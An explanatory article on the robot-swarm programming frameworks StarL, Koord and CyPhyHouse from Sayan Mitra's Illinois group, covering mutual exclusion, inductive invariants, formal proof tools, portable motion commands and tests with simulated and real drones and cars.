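# StarL, Koord and CyPhyHouse: Sayan Mitra's programming frameworks for robot swarms

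## Why programs for teams of robots are hard to write and to prove safe

StarL, Koord and CyPhyHouse are software systems for programming teams of robots. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign built them one after another between about 2012 and 2020. All three had much the same goal, which was to let a programmer write one program for the whole team, prove it safe, simulate it, and run it on different kinds of robot. The group usually calls such a program a distributed robotics application. Each robot runs its own copy, and the copies coordinate by sending messages. Typical uses are formation flying, package delivery and searching a building.

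Mitra, a professor of electrical and computer engineering, came to robots from verification, the field concerned with proving that systems behave as intended. Mitra's faculty profile, *Sayan Mitra*, lists a 2007 doctorate from MIT on hybrid systems, which combine software steps with continuous motion. Nancy Lynch, a leading theorist of distributed algorithms, was Mitra's adviser. StarL started with Mitra's student Adam Zimmerman. Zimmerman (2013), in *StarL for programming reliable robotic networks*, presented it as a collection of building-block functions in Java for Android devices. The group then connected StarL to a theorem prover, and Yixiao Lin, with Mitra and Shuting Li, later redesigned it as a language whose programs could run on different kinds of robot. Ritwika Ghosh then developed a new language, Koord, with Chiao Hsieh, Sasa Misailovic and Mitra, and wrote a 2020 dissertation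 on it. CyPhyHouse is the toolchain that compiles Koord programs, simulates them and runs them on drones and small cars. Mitra led that project with Geir Dullerud of the university's mechanical engineering department.

### Two robots and one zone

The group's paper *StarL* (2015) gives the example of a road intersection divided into four zones, where no two vehicles may occupy the same zone at the same time. This requirement is called mutual exclusion, and two robots and a single zone are enough to show why it is hard to guarantee.

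An obvious program gives each robot a flag that means "I am in the zone". Each robot sends the other a message whenever its flag changes, and enters if its copy of the other's flag is down. This can fail when both robots arrive together. Robot 1 checks its copy of robot 2's flag, finds it down, raises its own flag, sends the message and drives in. Before the message arrives, robot 2 checks its copy of robot 1's flag, finds it down as well, and drives in too. If the message never arrives, robot 2 can make the same mistake for as long as robot 1 is inside. Making each robot ask permission and wait for a reply prevents this, but a lost reply then leaves a robot waiting at the edge forever unless the program has a rule for resending or giving up.

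The same flawed program works when robot 1 arrives a few seconds early. The crash happens only when events occur in a particular order, and the number of possible orders grows very fast with the number of robots. If each robot takes one step, two robots can act in two orders and ten robots in 3,628,800. A single test run tries one of them. In their survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2019), Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues conclude that testing and simulation alone are not enough to ensure that autonomous robots are correct.

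Robots also keep moving while the software computes. A robot travelling at one metre a second is ten centimetres past the position in a reading that is a tenth of a second old. It may also fail to stop where it should. Ghosh, Hsieh and colleagues, in *Koord*, found that a simulated drone with a poorly tuned controller overshot its target and left the permitted area. So if robot 1 gives up the zone as soon as its latest reading lies outside, part of the robot may still be inside when robot 2 gets permission to enter. Lin, Mitra and Li (2018), in *Porting Code Across Simple Mobile Robots*, limit the guarantee of their system's "done" signal to the robot's recorded position, and a conclusion about its physical position needs further assumptions about the sensors and the dynamics.

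### Coordination and control in the same code

A program for the shared zone must handle both coordination, deciding which robots may enter, and control, driving each robot to the right place without overshooting. Coordination is platform-independent because it can be identical for a car and a drone, while control depends on the platform's hardware, the way it moves and the controller that steers it.

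Programmers nevertheless tended to write the two together. According to *StarL*, the research groups behind the robot demonstrations of the preceding decade each used their own hardware and software architecture, which was often proprietary and left little scope for reuse. A lab with one kind of robot and one demonstration has little reason to separate the parts. Ghosh and colleagues also complain that existing robotics languages were tied to particular platforms and mixed low-level sensing, communication and control with the logic of the application.

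The theory was split in the same way. Control theorists modelled the robots' motion in detail and left out message delays, while computer scientists did the reverse. Each group could prove theorems about its own half of the problem by assuming that the other half behaved ideally, and people who built real systems added ad hoc fixes for lost messages, noise and obstacles.

Lin and colleagues estimate that deploying a new algorithm on a hardware platform takes "weeks", and that porting an existing application to a platform with different dynamics, or to a mixed fleet, takes "months". *CyPhyHouse* (Ghosh, Jansch-Porto and colleagues, 2019) gives "weeks, not hours" for developing, simulating and debugging a new application for even one mobile robot, not counting the work of building the robot. These are the group's own estimates, given without measurements, and are best read as reports of practical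 experience.

Code that mixes coordination with control is also harder to check. In *Illinois researchers accelerate autonomous tech development*, a university article (Mitra, Misailovic and Roehrs, 2021), Misailovic describes robot applications as "hyper-targeted for a specific hardware platform", which complicates debugging and verification as well as porting. If wheels are replaced with rotors, the whole safety argument must be checked again, including the part about which robot holds the zone, even though that part hasn't changed. *Separation of Distributed Coordination and Control for Programming Reliable Robotics* (Ghosh, 2020) gives this as the main reason for separating coordination from control, so that each can go to the community that already has methods for it.

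The Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used set of open-source libraries, had already removed some of the labour. A robot's software components use it to exchange messages. A component publishes data under a named topic, and any component that subscribes to the topic receives it. For instance, a positioning system can publish a drone's location, and a motion controller can subscribe to it without containing any code for the positioning system's cameras. The ROS community has also written drivers for many kinds of hardware. CyPhyHouse runs on top of ROS.

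In the group's view, ROS lacked built-in support for coordination between robots and any automatic way to port a program. In the CyPhyHouse paper, Ghosh and colleagues go further and write that no existing robotics library offered either coordination or easy portability. That may be true of libraries, but their comparison table lists ROSBuzz, a system built around a language called Buzz, as supporting both multi-robot and mixed-platform work. It also lists Drona, a framework that its developers had so far deployed only on drones, as supporting formal verification. The gap was narrower than their claim suggests, though by the group's scoring no other system in the table combined all of these features.

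### Invariants, and why a true one can resist proof

"The two robots are never both in the zone" is an example of an invariant, a statement that is true in every state the system can reach. Checking an invariant by listing the reachable states is infeasible for most robot programs, because there are far too many states and position varies continuously. Proofs usually use induction instead. An inductive invariant is a statement that is true at the start and, if true before any possible step, is still true after it. Every inductive invariant is an invariant, because no sequence of steps can make it false. But some invariants are not inductive, and much of the work in the group's proofs comes from that.

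Suppose the two robots share a lock, whose value is *free*, *1* or *2*. At the start both robots are outside and the lock is free. Robot *i* can take three kinds of step:

- *Take*: if the lock is free, set it to *i*.
- *Enter*: if the lock is *i*, go inside.
- *Leave*: if inside, go outside and set the lock to free.

Let S be the statement that the robots are not both inside. S is an invariant of this program, but it is not inductive. Consider the state in which robot 1 is inside, robot 2 is outside, and the lock has the value 2. The program can never reach this state, but S holds in it. Robot 2 may then enter, because the lock is 2, and S fails. An induction has to cover every state in which S holds, reachable or not.

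The solution is to prove a stronger statement, T, that any robot inside the zone holds the lock. T is true at the start because nobody is inside. *Take* requires a free lock, so by T the zone is empty, and *Take* leaves it empty. *Enter* requires the lock to be *i*, so by T the other robot is outside, and robot *i* holds the lock as it enters. When robot *i* leaves, the other robot is outside by T, so the zone becomes empty. T is therefore inductive. It also implies S, because the lock cannot be both 1 and 2 at once.

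The intersection proof in *StarL* follows this pattern. Its key step is to prove a stronger inductive invariant: a moving vehicle has exclusive access to all the zones still on its route. This implies that no two vehicles share a zone. But someone has to think of T, and finding it can take more ingenuity than checking it. The toy version also treats "go inside" as an instantaneous step. For a real robot, S is a claim about a moving body, so a proof needs some further condition on how that body moves between software steps.

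### Three kinds of proof tool

The group used three kinds of tool for such proofs. One is the interactive theorem prover, in which a person writes definitions and theorems in a formal logic and guides the proof, while the computer checks each step. StarL used the prover PVS. Working with a prover takes skilled labour, but a single proof can cover any number of robots, as the intersection proof did.

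An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a logical formula about numbers, arrays and the like, and automatically searches for values that make it true. To test whether S is inductive, one gives the solver a formula describing a state where S holds and a step after which it fails. If the formula has no solution, the program's steps preserve S. If it has one, the solver returns it as a counterexample, such as the state above with robot 1 inside and the lock set to 2. Koord's prover uses a solver called Z3, and each of its published checks covers a team of fixed size, up to 15 robots.

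Reachability analysis handles the motion by computing a region that contains every state a moving system can reach from given starting states. For most realistic models no algorithm can compute the exact region, so the tools compute a larger one that contains it. If this larger region contains no unsafe states, the robot is safe. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, Ghosh explains, because the robot may be unsafe or the region may just be too coarse. Koord's case studies use DryVR, a tool that Mitra had earlier helped to develop. It estimates the region from sample simulations, so it doesn't need a complete mathematical model of the robot, but its guarantee is only probabilistic.

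### Keeping the programmer

By 2020 Mitra was describing the whole effort as a search for abstractions, building blocks that hide detail a programmer should not have to handle. In *Abstractions for programming distributed robotic applications*, a talk given that October, Mitra (2020) called the right abstractions the key to unlocking the potential of connected vehicles and robot teams, and presented Koord as the result of the search. In the 2021 university article, Mitra compares such abstractions to the x86 instruction set, a fixed list of operations that lets the same application run on computers from different manufacturers. For robots the equivalent might be an instruction such as "go to this point", which means the same thing for a robot with wheels as for one with rotors. Majumdar (2021), in *Foundations of Programming Cyber-Physical Systems*, a keynote about a separate project at the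 Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, also held that language abstractions for such systems were still missing.

In an alternative approach called "correct-by-construction" synthesis, a person states a requirement and an algorithm generates a program that meets it. The requirement is usually written in temporal logic, a notation for claims about time such as "the robots are never both in the zone" and "every robot that asks eventually gets in". Luckcuck and colleagues list work of this kind on a driverless car in city traffic.

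With synthesis, nobody has to invent T, because the algorithm builds the program to satisfy its specification. When the requirement changes, the programmer edits a sentence of the specification and runs the algorithm again. Some methods can also report that no program meets the requirement, which a programmer might not suspect for weeks. The specification for two robots and one zone is two lines long, and granting a shared resource to two competing clients is a textbook exercise for synthesis tools.

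Mitra's group disagrees with this school about the role of the user. Lin and colleagues want human creativity to remain central in writing the step-by-step program. They would automate the tedious and error-prone parts of low-level coordination and control, such as sending the messages that keep shared variables consistent and steering a robot to a point. The CyPhyHouse paper repeats this position and calls it a "basic assumption". That description seems right, since the group argues from a view of what programming robots involves and doesn't test the two approaches against each other. Their worry about synthesis is reasonable, because the states an algorithm must search multiply with every robot added, and a full requirement for a task like collaborative mapping is much harder to write down than the rule for one zone. But a program written by hand can be wrong, so the group has to prove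 such programs correct, which synthesis was meant to make unnecessary.

The group does accept synthesis for some parts of the problem. Mitra's profile lists several papers on synthesizing controllers, including algorithms that generate the control for reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles. This is the platform-dependent half of the problem, where the requirement is short and the work is tedious. The group wants a person to write the other half, the team's logic.

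## StarL, 2012 to 2016: from an Android library to a portable language

Mitra's group had often seen that logic go wrong. *Static and Dynamic Analysis of Timed Distributed Traces*, a 2012 paper by Duggirala, Johnson and colleagues, describes a year of writing applications on an early version of StarL, including a chat program, a distributed search and a traffic controller for small robots. The first version of almost every application violated some safety or progress property that they expected it to have. They often could not reproduce the violation, so finding its cause was slow.

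### Checking a run from the robots' own logs

Their remedy was a tool that checks a run after it has finished. Each robot logs its own state, timestamped by its own clock. Checking whether two robots ever came within ten centimetres of each other requires combining logs to work out where the whole team was at one instant, but the clocks disagree slightly and the robots keep moving between entries.

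The tool first works out when each robot could have made each entry. If a clock is accurate to within σ, an entry stamped *c* was made between *c* − σ and *c* + σ. Messages can narrow this interval, because a robot can't receive a message before another sends it. The tool then uses limits on a robot's velocity to bound its position between entries. Suppose a robot was at 100 centimetres at one entry and at 110 half a second later, and its speed never exceeds 50 centimetres a second. Halfway between the entries, it was within 12.5 centimetres of both positions, so it was between 97.5 and 112.5 centimetres, or within a wider range if the clocks are uncertain.

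Finally, the solver Z3 searches for a moment at which positions within these ranges would violate the property. If there is no such moment, the property held throughout the run. If there is one, the result is inconclusive, as in any reachability analysis that overestimates the reachable states.

Duggirala and colleagues took logs of up to four robots from Android devices running the applications, and used a simulator running the same application code for larger teams of up to 20. Checking that 20 robots stayed at least 10 centimetres apart during a five-minute run took 35 seconds with log entries every half second, and more than 20 minutes with entries every 75 milliseconds. In a shorter run with 12 robots, the tool confirmed that they stayed at least 2.5 centimetres apart, but did not confirm a separation of 10 centimetres. The simulator's detailed record showed that two robots had come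 within 10 centimetres of each other for about 200 milliseconds.

Small differences in timing uncertainty could change the tool's result. In a four-robot run with velocities uncertain by 20 centimetres a second, the tool could confirm the 10-centimetre separation when the entry times were known to within 5 milliseconds, but not when they were known only to within 10 milliseconds.

The tool also found two deadlocks in the traffic application, each in a run with four robots. In one, robot 1 had taken the locks on all the intersections and then halted because it was too close to robot 2, which was waiting for robot 1 to release a lock. In the other, robot 3 had finished its route and was standing on the point that robot 4 had to reach. Both deadlocks depended on the robots' positions, so checking the locks alone would not have revealed them.

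However, a clean result covers only the run that the robots recorded. Ruling out a collision in every run requires reasoning about the program itself.

### Building blocks with guarantees

Zimmerman designed StarL's functions to make such arguments easier. Each function came with a precise guarantee, so a programmer who combined several could derive the safety of the whole application from their guarantees and some assumptions about the environment. In the thesis, Zimmerman demonstrated this with a distributed search, a painting application and geocast, which sends a message to every robot in a given area. In the painting demonstration, which Robotic Magazine's *Robotic Swarm doing painting* describes, one robot handed out the lines of a drawing, and the others painted their lines and came back for more. In Zimmerman's experiments, performance scaled as expected when more robots took part.

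In the 2015 paper *StarL*, Lin and Mitra gave all the building blocks a uniform interface. A program calls a function to start a block, then watches status variables that the block updates. To use mutual exclusion, for instance, a program requests a set of resources, waits until a variable called *crit* becomes true, uses the resources and releases them. Each block has a safety guarantee, which is an invariant, and a progress guarantee.

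| Building block | Safety | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | No two robots hold the same resource | If holders always release within some time limit, every robot that asks gets access within another |
| Registration | Robots that finish at about the same time have the same list of participants, and everyone on it asked to join | A robot that asks to join is on the list within a time limit |
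| Leader election | Robots that start at about the same time agree on the leader, who is one of the candidates | The election succeeds within a time limit |
| Geocast | A robot that stays outside the area does not receive the message | A robot that stays inside the area receives it within a time limit |
| Motion | The robot stays outside a region that the program specifies | When the block reports arrival, the robot is near its target |

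The time limits depend on assumptions, above all that the network delivers messages promptly. Lin and Mitra therefore designed the Java code so that it always keeps the safety guarantees and makes a best effort at progress. Mutual exclusion used a modified version of the Ricart–Agrawala algorithm, in which a robot waits for permission from the other participants before entering the critical section. If a reply is late, the robot waits longer. The motion block's "progress" guarantee is weaker than the others because it doesn't ensure that the robot will ever arrive.

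Each robot was an iRobot Create, a small wheeled machine similar to the Roomba vacuum cleaner, with an Android phone as its controller. The phones exchanged messages over Wi-Fi, and OptiTrack, an indoor camera system, supplied the robots' positions. StarL's software stack had five layers. The physical and platform layers at the bottom were specific to this hardware. Above them, the logic layer wrapped the low-level methods in more convenient ones, the interface layer held the status variables, and the application layer contained the building blocks and the programs. The simulator replaced only the bottom two layers, so it ran the same Java application as the robots. Users could set message delays and losses, add obstacles or hostile robots, and make robots crash.

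### Crossing the intersection

The road intersection from the previous section was the paper's main example. Its four inner zones are A, B, C and D. Vehicles arrive in the outer zones A0, B0, C0 and D0 and leave through A1, B1, C1 and D1. Every vehicle runs the same program:

1. Register, and wait until the vehicles have agreed on a list of participants.
2. Request all the inner zones on the planned path at once, and wait until the mutual exclusion block grants the whole set.
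3. Drive along the path, releasing each zone after reaching the next.
4. On reaching the departure zone, release the last inner zone.

A vehicle with the path A0-A-A1 needs only zone A, and one with the path D0-D-B-B1 needs D and B. These sets don't overlap, so the two vehicles can cross at the same time. A third vehicle, with the path A0-A-C-D-D1, arrives after the first has left. It needs A, C and D, so it must wait at the edge while the second vehicle holds D, even though A and C are empty. Once the second vehicle moves into B and releases D, the third can get all three zones and start crossing while the second is still in the intersection.

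Leaving A and C empty wastes some road, but if vehicles took zones one at a time, they could deadlock. Four vehicles going straight across could each enter their first zone and then wait forever for the next, which another of them occupies. Duggirala and colleagues had warned of this kind of deadlock in the earlier traffic application, where robots locked one intersection at a time.

### What the theorem prover checked

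Lin and Mitra modelled the intersection program in PVS as a timed automaton, a state machine in which time can also pass between steps. The safety proof has three parts.

First, the sets of zones that the mutual exclusion block has granted to different vehicles are disjoint. Second, a moving vehicle's granted set contains every zone remaining on its path, which is the stronger inductive invariant described earlier. This becomes true when the vehicle starts moving, because it has just received every zone it asked for. It stays true when the vehicle releases a zone, because that zone leaves both the remaining path and the granted set. Third, two moving vehicles are never in the same zone, because their granted sets are disjoint.

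The model has no variable for a vehicle's position, though. It treats the first zone on the remaining path as the one the vehicle occupies, and a moving vehicle can release that zone at any time. In the Java program, the vehicle releases a zone when it has stopped near its next destination. Part of the vehicle may still be in the old zone at that point, as in the two-robot example, and the PVS proof doesn't rule that out.

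The model and the Java code were also written separately by hand, so the proof could have missed an error in the Java code. Lin and Mitra left for future work a compiler that would generate both from one program. To keep the example short, they omitted registration and timing from the theory they presented, so the proof also didn't cover the vehicles' agreement on who is taking part. They assumed that no process fails and no robot gets stuck. The safety theorem would hold even for a program that kept every vehicle waiting forever. They stated progress lemmas, for instance that every vehicle eventually finishes crossing, but deferred the proofs to a later paper.

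Lin and Mitra described StarL as the first framework, to their knowledge, for verified distributed robot software. It used one set of building blocks for programming, simulation and proof. But the theorem was about a model of the coordination, and a programmer still had to match that model to the code by hand.

### Shared variables and a portable motion command

The 2015 version of StarL ran on one kind of robot. By 2016, Lin and colleagues had redesigned it as a language in which the same program could run on several kinds, though their paper is dated 2018.

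Robots running programs in the new language coordinate mainly through shared variables. A programmer declares whether one robot or several may write to a variable. When a robot sets *x* to 5, the runtime system detects the change and sends the variable's name, new value and a timestamp to the other robots, which update their copies. The programmer doesn't have to write these messages. In one example program, the robots race to a series of points, and a shared variable records which point is next. The robot that gets there first increases the variable by one, and the others then head for the new point. Ghosh, who wrote the StarL compiler, later used shared variables in Koord.

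A program consists of blocks, each with a precondition and an effect. The compiler turns them into *if* statements inside a Java loop, and a block's effect can run when its precondition is true. If several preconditions are true and the programmer has set no priority, the system picks one block arbitrarily. The PVS description of the intersection program had a similar form, a set of steps with conditions for when each may occur.

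StarL has a single movement command, *doReachAvoid(x, U)*, which tells the robot's controller to go to the point *x* while avoiding the region *U*. The program then reads three flags. *Done* means the robot has arrived near *x*, *failed* means it has come too close to *U*, and *active* means the controller is still trying.

To port a program, one needs to know exactly what these flags guarantee on any robot. Lin and colleagues defined them with two numbers that differ between platforms, a distance tolerance *q* and a dwell time *d*. Until the program issues another command, *done* obeys two rules:

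- If *done* is true, the robot's recorded position has been within *q* of the target at some time since the command.
- If the recorded position stays within *q* of the target for at least *d*, *done* becomes true and remains true.

The rules deliberately do not specify whether a drone sets the flag if it flies through the target area in less than the dwell time, because the runtime system needs some time to detect the drone. The first rule also concerns the past, so once *done* is true, it stays true even if wind carries the drone away.

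*Failed* follows the same two rules, with the forbidden region in place of the target. *Active* can be true only if neither of the other flags has been true since the command. When all three are false, the controller has abandoned the command, and the programmer has to decide what to do next.

All of this refers to the recorded position, the only one the controller can compare with the target. The error in that position varies between platforms, so a definition that included it would not be portable. Someone who knows the platform can account for this error. For example, if the recorded position is never more than 5 centimetres off and the tolerance is 10 centimetres, *done* implies that the robot's true position was within 15 centimetres of its target.

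By this definition, a port is correct if the rules still hold on the new robot with that robot's own known values of *q* and *d*. The controller has two parts. The first, the path planner, uses the same algorithm on every robot. It grows a tree of points outward from the current position, picking new points at random and simulating the robot's motion towards each. It adds a point only if the simulated path keeps far enough from the forbidden region. If the finished tree doesn't reach the target, the planner sets *active* to false, though a safe path may still exist.

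The second part, the waypoint tracker, steers the robot from one point of the path to the next, and a developer has to write it for each platform. The iRobot accepts commands to go straight, turn or follow a curve, whereas the AR Drone, a small quadcopter, needs settings for pitch, roll, turning speed and vertical speed. The developer must also supply hardware drivers and a model of the robot's motion. This porting work is the same whichever application will run on the robot.

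### Four waypoints and a gust of wind

Lin and colleagues tested portability in simulation by running one program on models of the iRobot and the AR Drone. The program sent a single robot to four points in turn, with a wall as the forbidden region. The drone was slower to reach the first point because it had to take off, but it reached the second and third much sooner than the iRobot. No two runs were alike, even on the same model, because the planner made random choices, thread timing varied, and the simulation included wind and sensor noise. The drone sometimes overshot its target.

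In one run, wind pushed the drone into the forbidden region, and the controller set the *failed* flag as defined. In the 2015 design, the motion block guaranteed that the robot would always stay outside the forbidden region. Under the 2016 rules, the controller only has to report a violation that lasts long enough. This guarantee is weaker but more realistic, because no controller can hold a light drone in place against every gust.

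The test shows that one program can drive two very different motion models. It used one robot at a time and a stationary wall, so it doesn't show whether a program that coordinates several robots can be ported. The group and a team at the University of Texas at Arlington had also deployed StarL applications on real iRobots and AR Drones, but the portability results come from the simulator. Lin and colleagues believed that the new language "dramatically" improved programmers' productivity, but they did not carry out a user study.

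### New users

Shuting Li observed in a 2016 bachelor's thesis, also titled *StarL*, that most first-time users found the old version of the framework complicated, especially those with little Java experience. Li built a web interface in which a user could write a program in the new language, compile and simulate it on a server, and plot the robots' paths without installing anything.

Outside Illinois, the best-documented use of StarL was at Vanderbilt University, in the group of Taylor Johnson, who had worked on the 2012 log-checking tool. *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) added a library to StarL that runs a related check during the mission. In every 200-millisecond control period, each quadcopter computes a region containing all the states it could reach in the next two seconds and broadcasts it. The others compare it with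 their own regions, allowing for differences between their clocks. If two regions are far enough apart, the drones cannot collide during the time that both regions cover. Otherwise the result is "uncertain". In a search application with eight quadcopters, the procedure took less than 30 milliseconds per drone on average, leaving most of the control period free for the controller.

The group also taught with StarL. CPS-VO's *Controlling Groups of Mobile Robots with StarL Android Apps* describes a half-day tutorial in which students wrote their own applications for quadcopters.

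Adding new drones was awkward. According to the notes for *StarL 1.5.1*, the version from Vanderbilt's VeriVITAL group, the controller for DJI drones still needed tuning, an Ehang drone had trouble taking off, and support for a 3DR drone was untested. The existing controller assumed the opposite sign for pitch from the one DJI used. These problems were all in the platform-dependent part of the software, where the 2016 design had put them. But the software also read every incoming position as belonging to one type of robot, and the developers listed support for several types at once as not yet implemented.

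## Koord and CyPhyHouse: one program for drones and cars

In StarL, a change to a shared variable reached the other robots whenever the message arrived. In Koord, the robots work in rounds of equal length, and each robot can read in one round what the others wrote in the previous one. This makes it possible to work out by hand what a team will do, but it requires the network to deliver every update in time for the next round.

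### LineForm, a program of about ten lines

Ghosh and colleagues introduce the language with LineForm, a program that spaces drones evenly along the line between two end drones, which stay where they are. Every drone runs the same program and knows the size of the team and its own number, *pid*. The numbers run from 0 at one end of the line to the highest at the other.

| Part of the program | In LineForm | Purpose |
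|---|---|---|
| Sensor port | *Motion.psn* | Gives the drone's latest position |
| Actuator port | *Motion.target* | Takes the point the drone should fly to |
| Shared variable | *x*, declared *allread* | Holds one reported position per drone |
| Event | *TargetUpdate* | Reports the position and sets a new target |

A port is a named variable that connects the program to the hardware. LineForm reads the vehicle's position from *Motion.psn*, whether cameras or a GPS receiver supply it, and writes a destination to *Motion.target* without specifying how the vehicle will get there. StarL's *doReachAvoid* command hid the same details, but Koord lets each module define its own ports. A mapping program in the Koord paper, for instance, uses a module with an extra port for laser scans.

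All robots can read every shared variable. If a variable is *allread*, each robot can write only its own entry, so drone 2 can change *x[2]* but not *x[1]*. Any robot can write to an *allwrite* variable. Koord also has local variables, which robots don't share, but LineForm needs none.

An event has a precondition and an effect, like a block in StarL. The precondition of *TargetUpdate* is always true. Its effect copies *Motion.psn* into *x[pid]* and then, unless the drone is at an end, sets *Motion.target* to the midpoint between *x[pid − 1]* and *x[pid + 1]*.

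### What happens in a round

A round lasts a time δ, which is 0.1 seconds by default. In the first phase, each robot runs at most one event. The formal definition of the language treats these events as taking no time and allows the robots to run them in any order. In the second phase, δ passes while the controllers move the robots and the program's variables stay the same. At the end of the round, every robot receives new sensor readings and a fresh copy of the shared variables. A robot therefore sees its own writes immediately but other robots' writes only in the next round.

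Suppose four robots, numbered 0 to 3, stand on a line at positions 0, 1, 2 and 9. Robots 0 and 3 are the fixed ends. The shared positions are correct at the start, and each robot reaches its target within a round. The two inner robots then behave as follows.

| Round | Positions of robots 1 and 2 at the start | Their positions as the neighbours read them | New targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 5 |
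| 2 | 1 and 5 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 5 |
| 3 | 1 and 5 | 1 and 5 | 2.5 and 5 |
| 4 | 2.5 and 5 | 1 and 5 | 2.5 and 5 |
| 5 | 2.5 and 5 | 2.5 and 5 | 2.5 and 5.75 |

In round 1, robot 2 reports its position as 2 and then moves to 5. In round 2, it reports 5, but robot 1 still reads the old value and aims for 1 again. In round 3, robot 1 aims for 2.5, halfway between 0 and 5. A robot's move therefore affects its neighbour's target two rounds later.

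The targets approach 3 and 6, the only positions at which each inner robot is midway between its neighbours. The robots' combined distance from these positions starts at 6 and halves every two rounds, and by round 9 the targets are 2.875 and 5.9375. Ghosh's dissertation prints LineForm beside its textbook counterpart, in which each new position is the average of the neighbours' current positions. From the same start, the textbook rule gives 1 and 5, then 2.5 and 5, then 2.5 and 5.75. The Koord version goes through the same values but stays at each pair for two rounds.

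If the distances are in metres, robot 2 has to cover three metres in a tenth of a second, which no laboratory drone will do. A real drone would still be on its way when it received a new target in the next round.

The order in which the robots run their events doesn't affect LineForm, because no robot can see what the others have just written. Order does matter when several robots write to the same *allwrite* variable. Suppose two robots search a shared task list in the same round and both find task 1 free. Each takes it, and neither learns about the other until the next round. The program with flags for a shared road zone has the same flaw.

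Koord prevents this with the keyword *atomic*, which marks a group of statements that only one robot may run in any round. The second robot has to wait for a later round, and by then its copy of the list shows that task 1 is no longer available.

Treating events as instantaneous is a mild assumption. The drones' processors run at 1.4 gigahertz, so an event that needs 10,000 processor cycles takes about seven microseconds, less than 0.1 percent of even a 10-millisecond round. The assumption about communication is more demanding, because δ must be longer than the messages take to bring all the copies into agreement. The robots also need synchronized clocks or some other way to start each round together.

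### From the program to the vehicle

CyPhyHouse's compiler, written in Java, translates a Koord program into Python. Most of the resulting code is the same for every application. It is a loop that waits until all the robots are ready, runs an event and sleeps until δ has passed. The compiler fills in the variables and turns each event into an *if* statement. Ghosh notes that the compiler accepts some programs that the language's formal definition would not allow, because it permits any operation between types that Python permits.

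The Python program runs on top of the middleware, the layer that connects it to the network, sensors and controllers. When LineForm reads *Motion.psn*, the middleware supplies the latest position published on a ROS topic. When LineForm sets *Motion.target*, the middleware publishes commands for the vehicle's controller, and these commands depend on the type of vehicle. The simulated drone can fly in any direction, so the middleware sends it a velocity that points towards the target. A car can't move sideways and has a limited turning angle, so the middleware plans a path with gentle enough curves and then sends a series of steering commands.

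A configuration file selects the right version. For a car, it contains entries such as *bot_type: CAR* and *planner: RRT_CAR*, as well as the robot's number, the size of the team and the names of the ROS topics to use. To replace the car with a drone, a user edits this file but not the Koord program. To add a new kind of vehicle, someone has to write its controller and the class that connects it to the ports.

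### How the robots share memory

The group's two 2020 papers describe the shared memory differently. In the CyPhyHouse paper by Ghosh and colleagues, each robot broadcasts its changes over Wi-Fi using UDP, a protocol that sends packets without checking that they arrive. The Koord paper describes a "baseline" version with a central server. When a robot changes a variable, it updates its own copy and sends the new value to the server. Before the next round, all the robots copy the server's values. If several robots have written to the same variable, the last message to reach the server determines its value.

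Both versions depend on messages arriving promptly and reliably. The CyPhyHouse paper assumes that all the robots are on a single network node with little or no packet loss. The Koord paper requires all copies to agree within δ, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out failures. A late message is as bad for the program as a lost one. Longer rounds give slow messages more time to arrive, but the robots react less often.

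The effect of a missing update depends on the program. In LineForm, a drone would aim for a slightly outdated midpoint and correct itself once a newer position arrived. In a program that hands out tasks, a robot that missed an update could take a task another robot already had, or cross that robot's path.

The team of robots also has to stay the same. Ghosh writes that CyPhyHouse has some infrastructure for detecting robots that join or leave, but that Koord's formal definition does not cover such changes. Ghosh and colleagues defend the fixed team by arguing that people are initially designing applications such as warehouse management and delivery for a known set of robots.

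### Sharing out a list of points

In the group's main test application, a team of robots receives a list of points, which could represent delivery addresses or places to photograph. Exactly one robot must visit each point, and no two robots may come closer than a set distance. The Koord program is fewer than 50 lines long and has two events, *Assign* and *Complete*.

A robot without a task runs *Assign*, most of which is inside an atomic block:

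1. Look through the shared list for a task that nobody has taken.
2. Ask the path planner for a path to it.
3. Check that path against the paths that the other robots have published.
4. If the path is clear, mark the task as taken, publish the path and send it to the controller.
5. If it isn't, publish the current position, so that the others keep away from it, and try again in a later round.

When the robot arrives, *Complete* replaces its published path with its current position, and the rest of the path becomes available to others.

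Each robot reserves its whole path before it moves. Unlike a vehicle at StarL's intersection, it keeps the part behind it reserved until it arrives. This makes the program simpler, but other robots wait longer.

The program contains no rule about which vehicle should take which point. A car's planner finds no path to a point in the air, so the car never takes one. Likewise, a drone's planner can reject points on the ground.

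### Simulations

The simulator runs the same compiled program as the vehicles, with one process for each robot. Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator, replaces only the vehicles' physics and sensors. A simulation of 16 drones created more than 1,400 ROS topics and 1,600 threads.

To measure how well this scales, Ghosh and colleagues ran LineForm with 6 to 12 drones and a program that forms a square with 9 and 16, each for up to two minutes on a 32-core workstation. The simulation slowed down as they added drones. The packets each drone received per second grew in proportion to the size of the team, so total traffic grew with the square of the team size. This is a problem for Koord, which needs every message to arrive within the round. The group suggested reducing the load with a more advanced design for the shared memory.

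Ghosh also simulated the task-allocation program with 40 tasks and various mixtures of cars and drones. Larger teams spent more time resolving conflicts between paths, and the total time to finish stayed roughly the same. Ghosh notes that the robots' varying choices of task and path affected these results.

### Tests with real cars and drones

The group built its own vehicles from off-the-shelf parts. The drone measured 40 by 40 centimetres and carried a Raspberry Pi computer. Its autopilot software was designed for GPS, so the group converted the indoor positions into geographic coordinates. The car followed an open-source design from MIT and had a more powerful NVIDIA computer. Both operated in an arena of 7 × 8 × 3 metres with eight Vicon motion-capture cameras, which located them to within a millimetre. Each vehicle received only its own position from the cameras and received information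 about the others through Koord's shared variables.

In one test, a car visited the points on the ground and a drone visited those in the air. The group then added a second car by changing the configuration file. In another test, two cars had conflicting paths. One got its task first and set off after 0.38 seconds, and the other waited until the first had arrived and released its path.

Ghosh and colleagues ran the task-allocation program more than 100 times with different combinations of up to four vehicles. Three vehicles took about 110 seconds on average to visit 20 points. Four took about 90 seconds, averaged over 70 runs. If the time had fallen in proportion to the number of vehicles, four would have taken about 83 seconds, so waiting for clear paths slowed the larger team relatively little.

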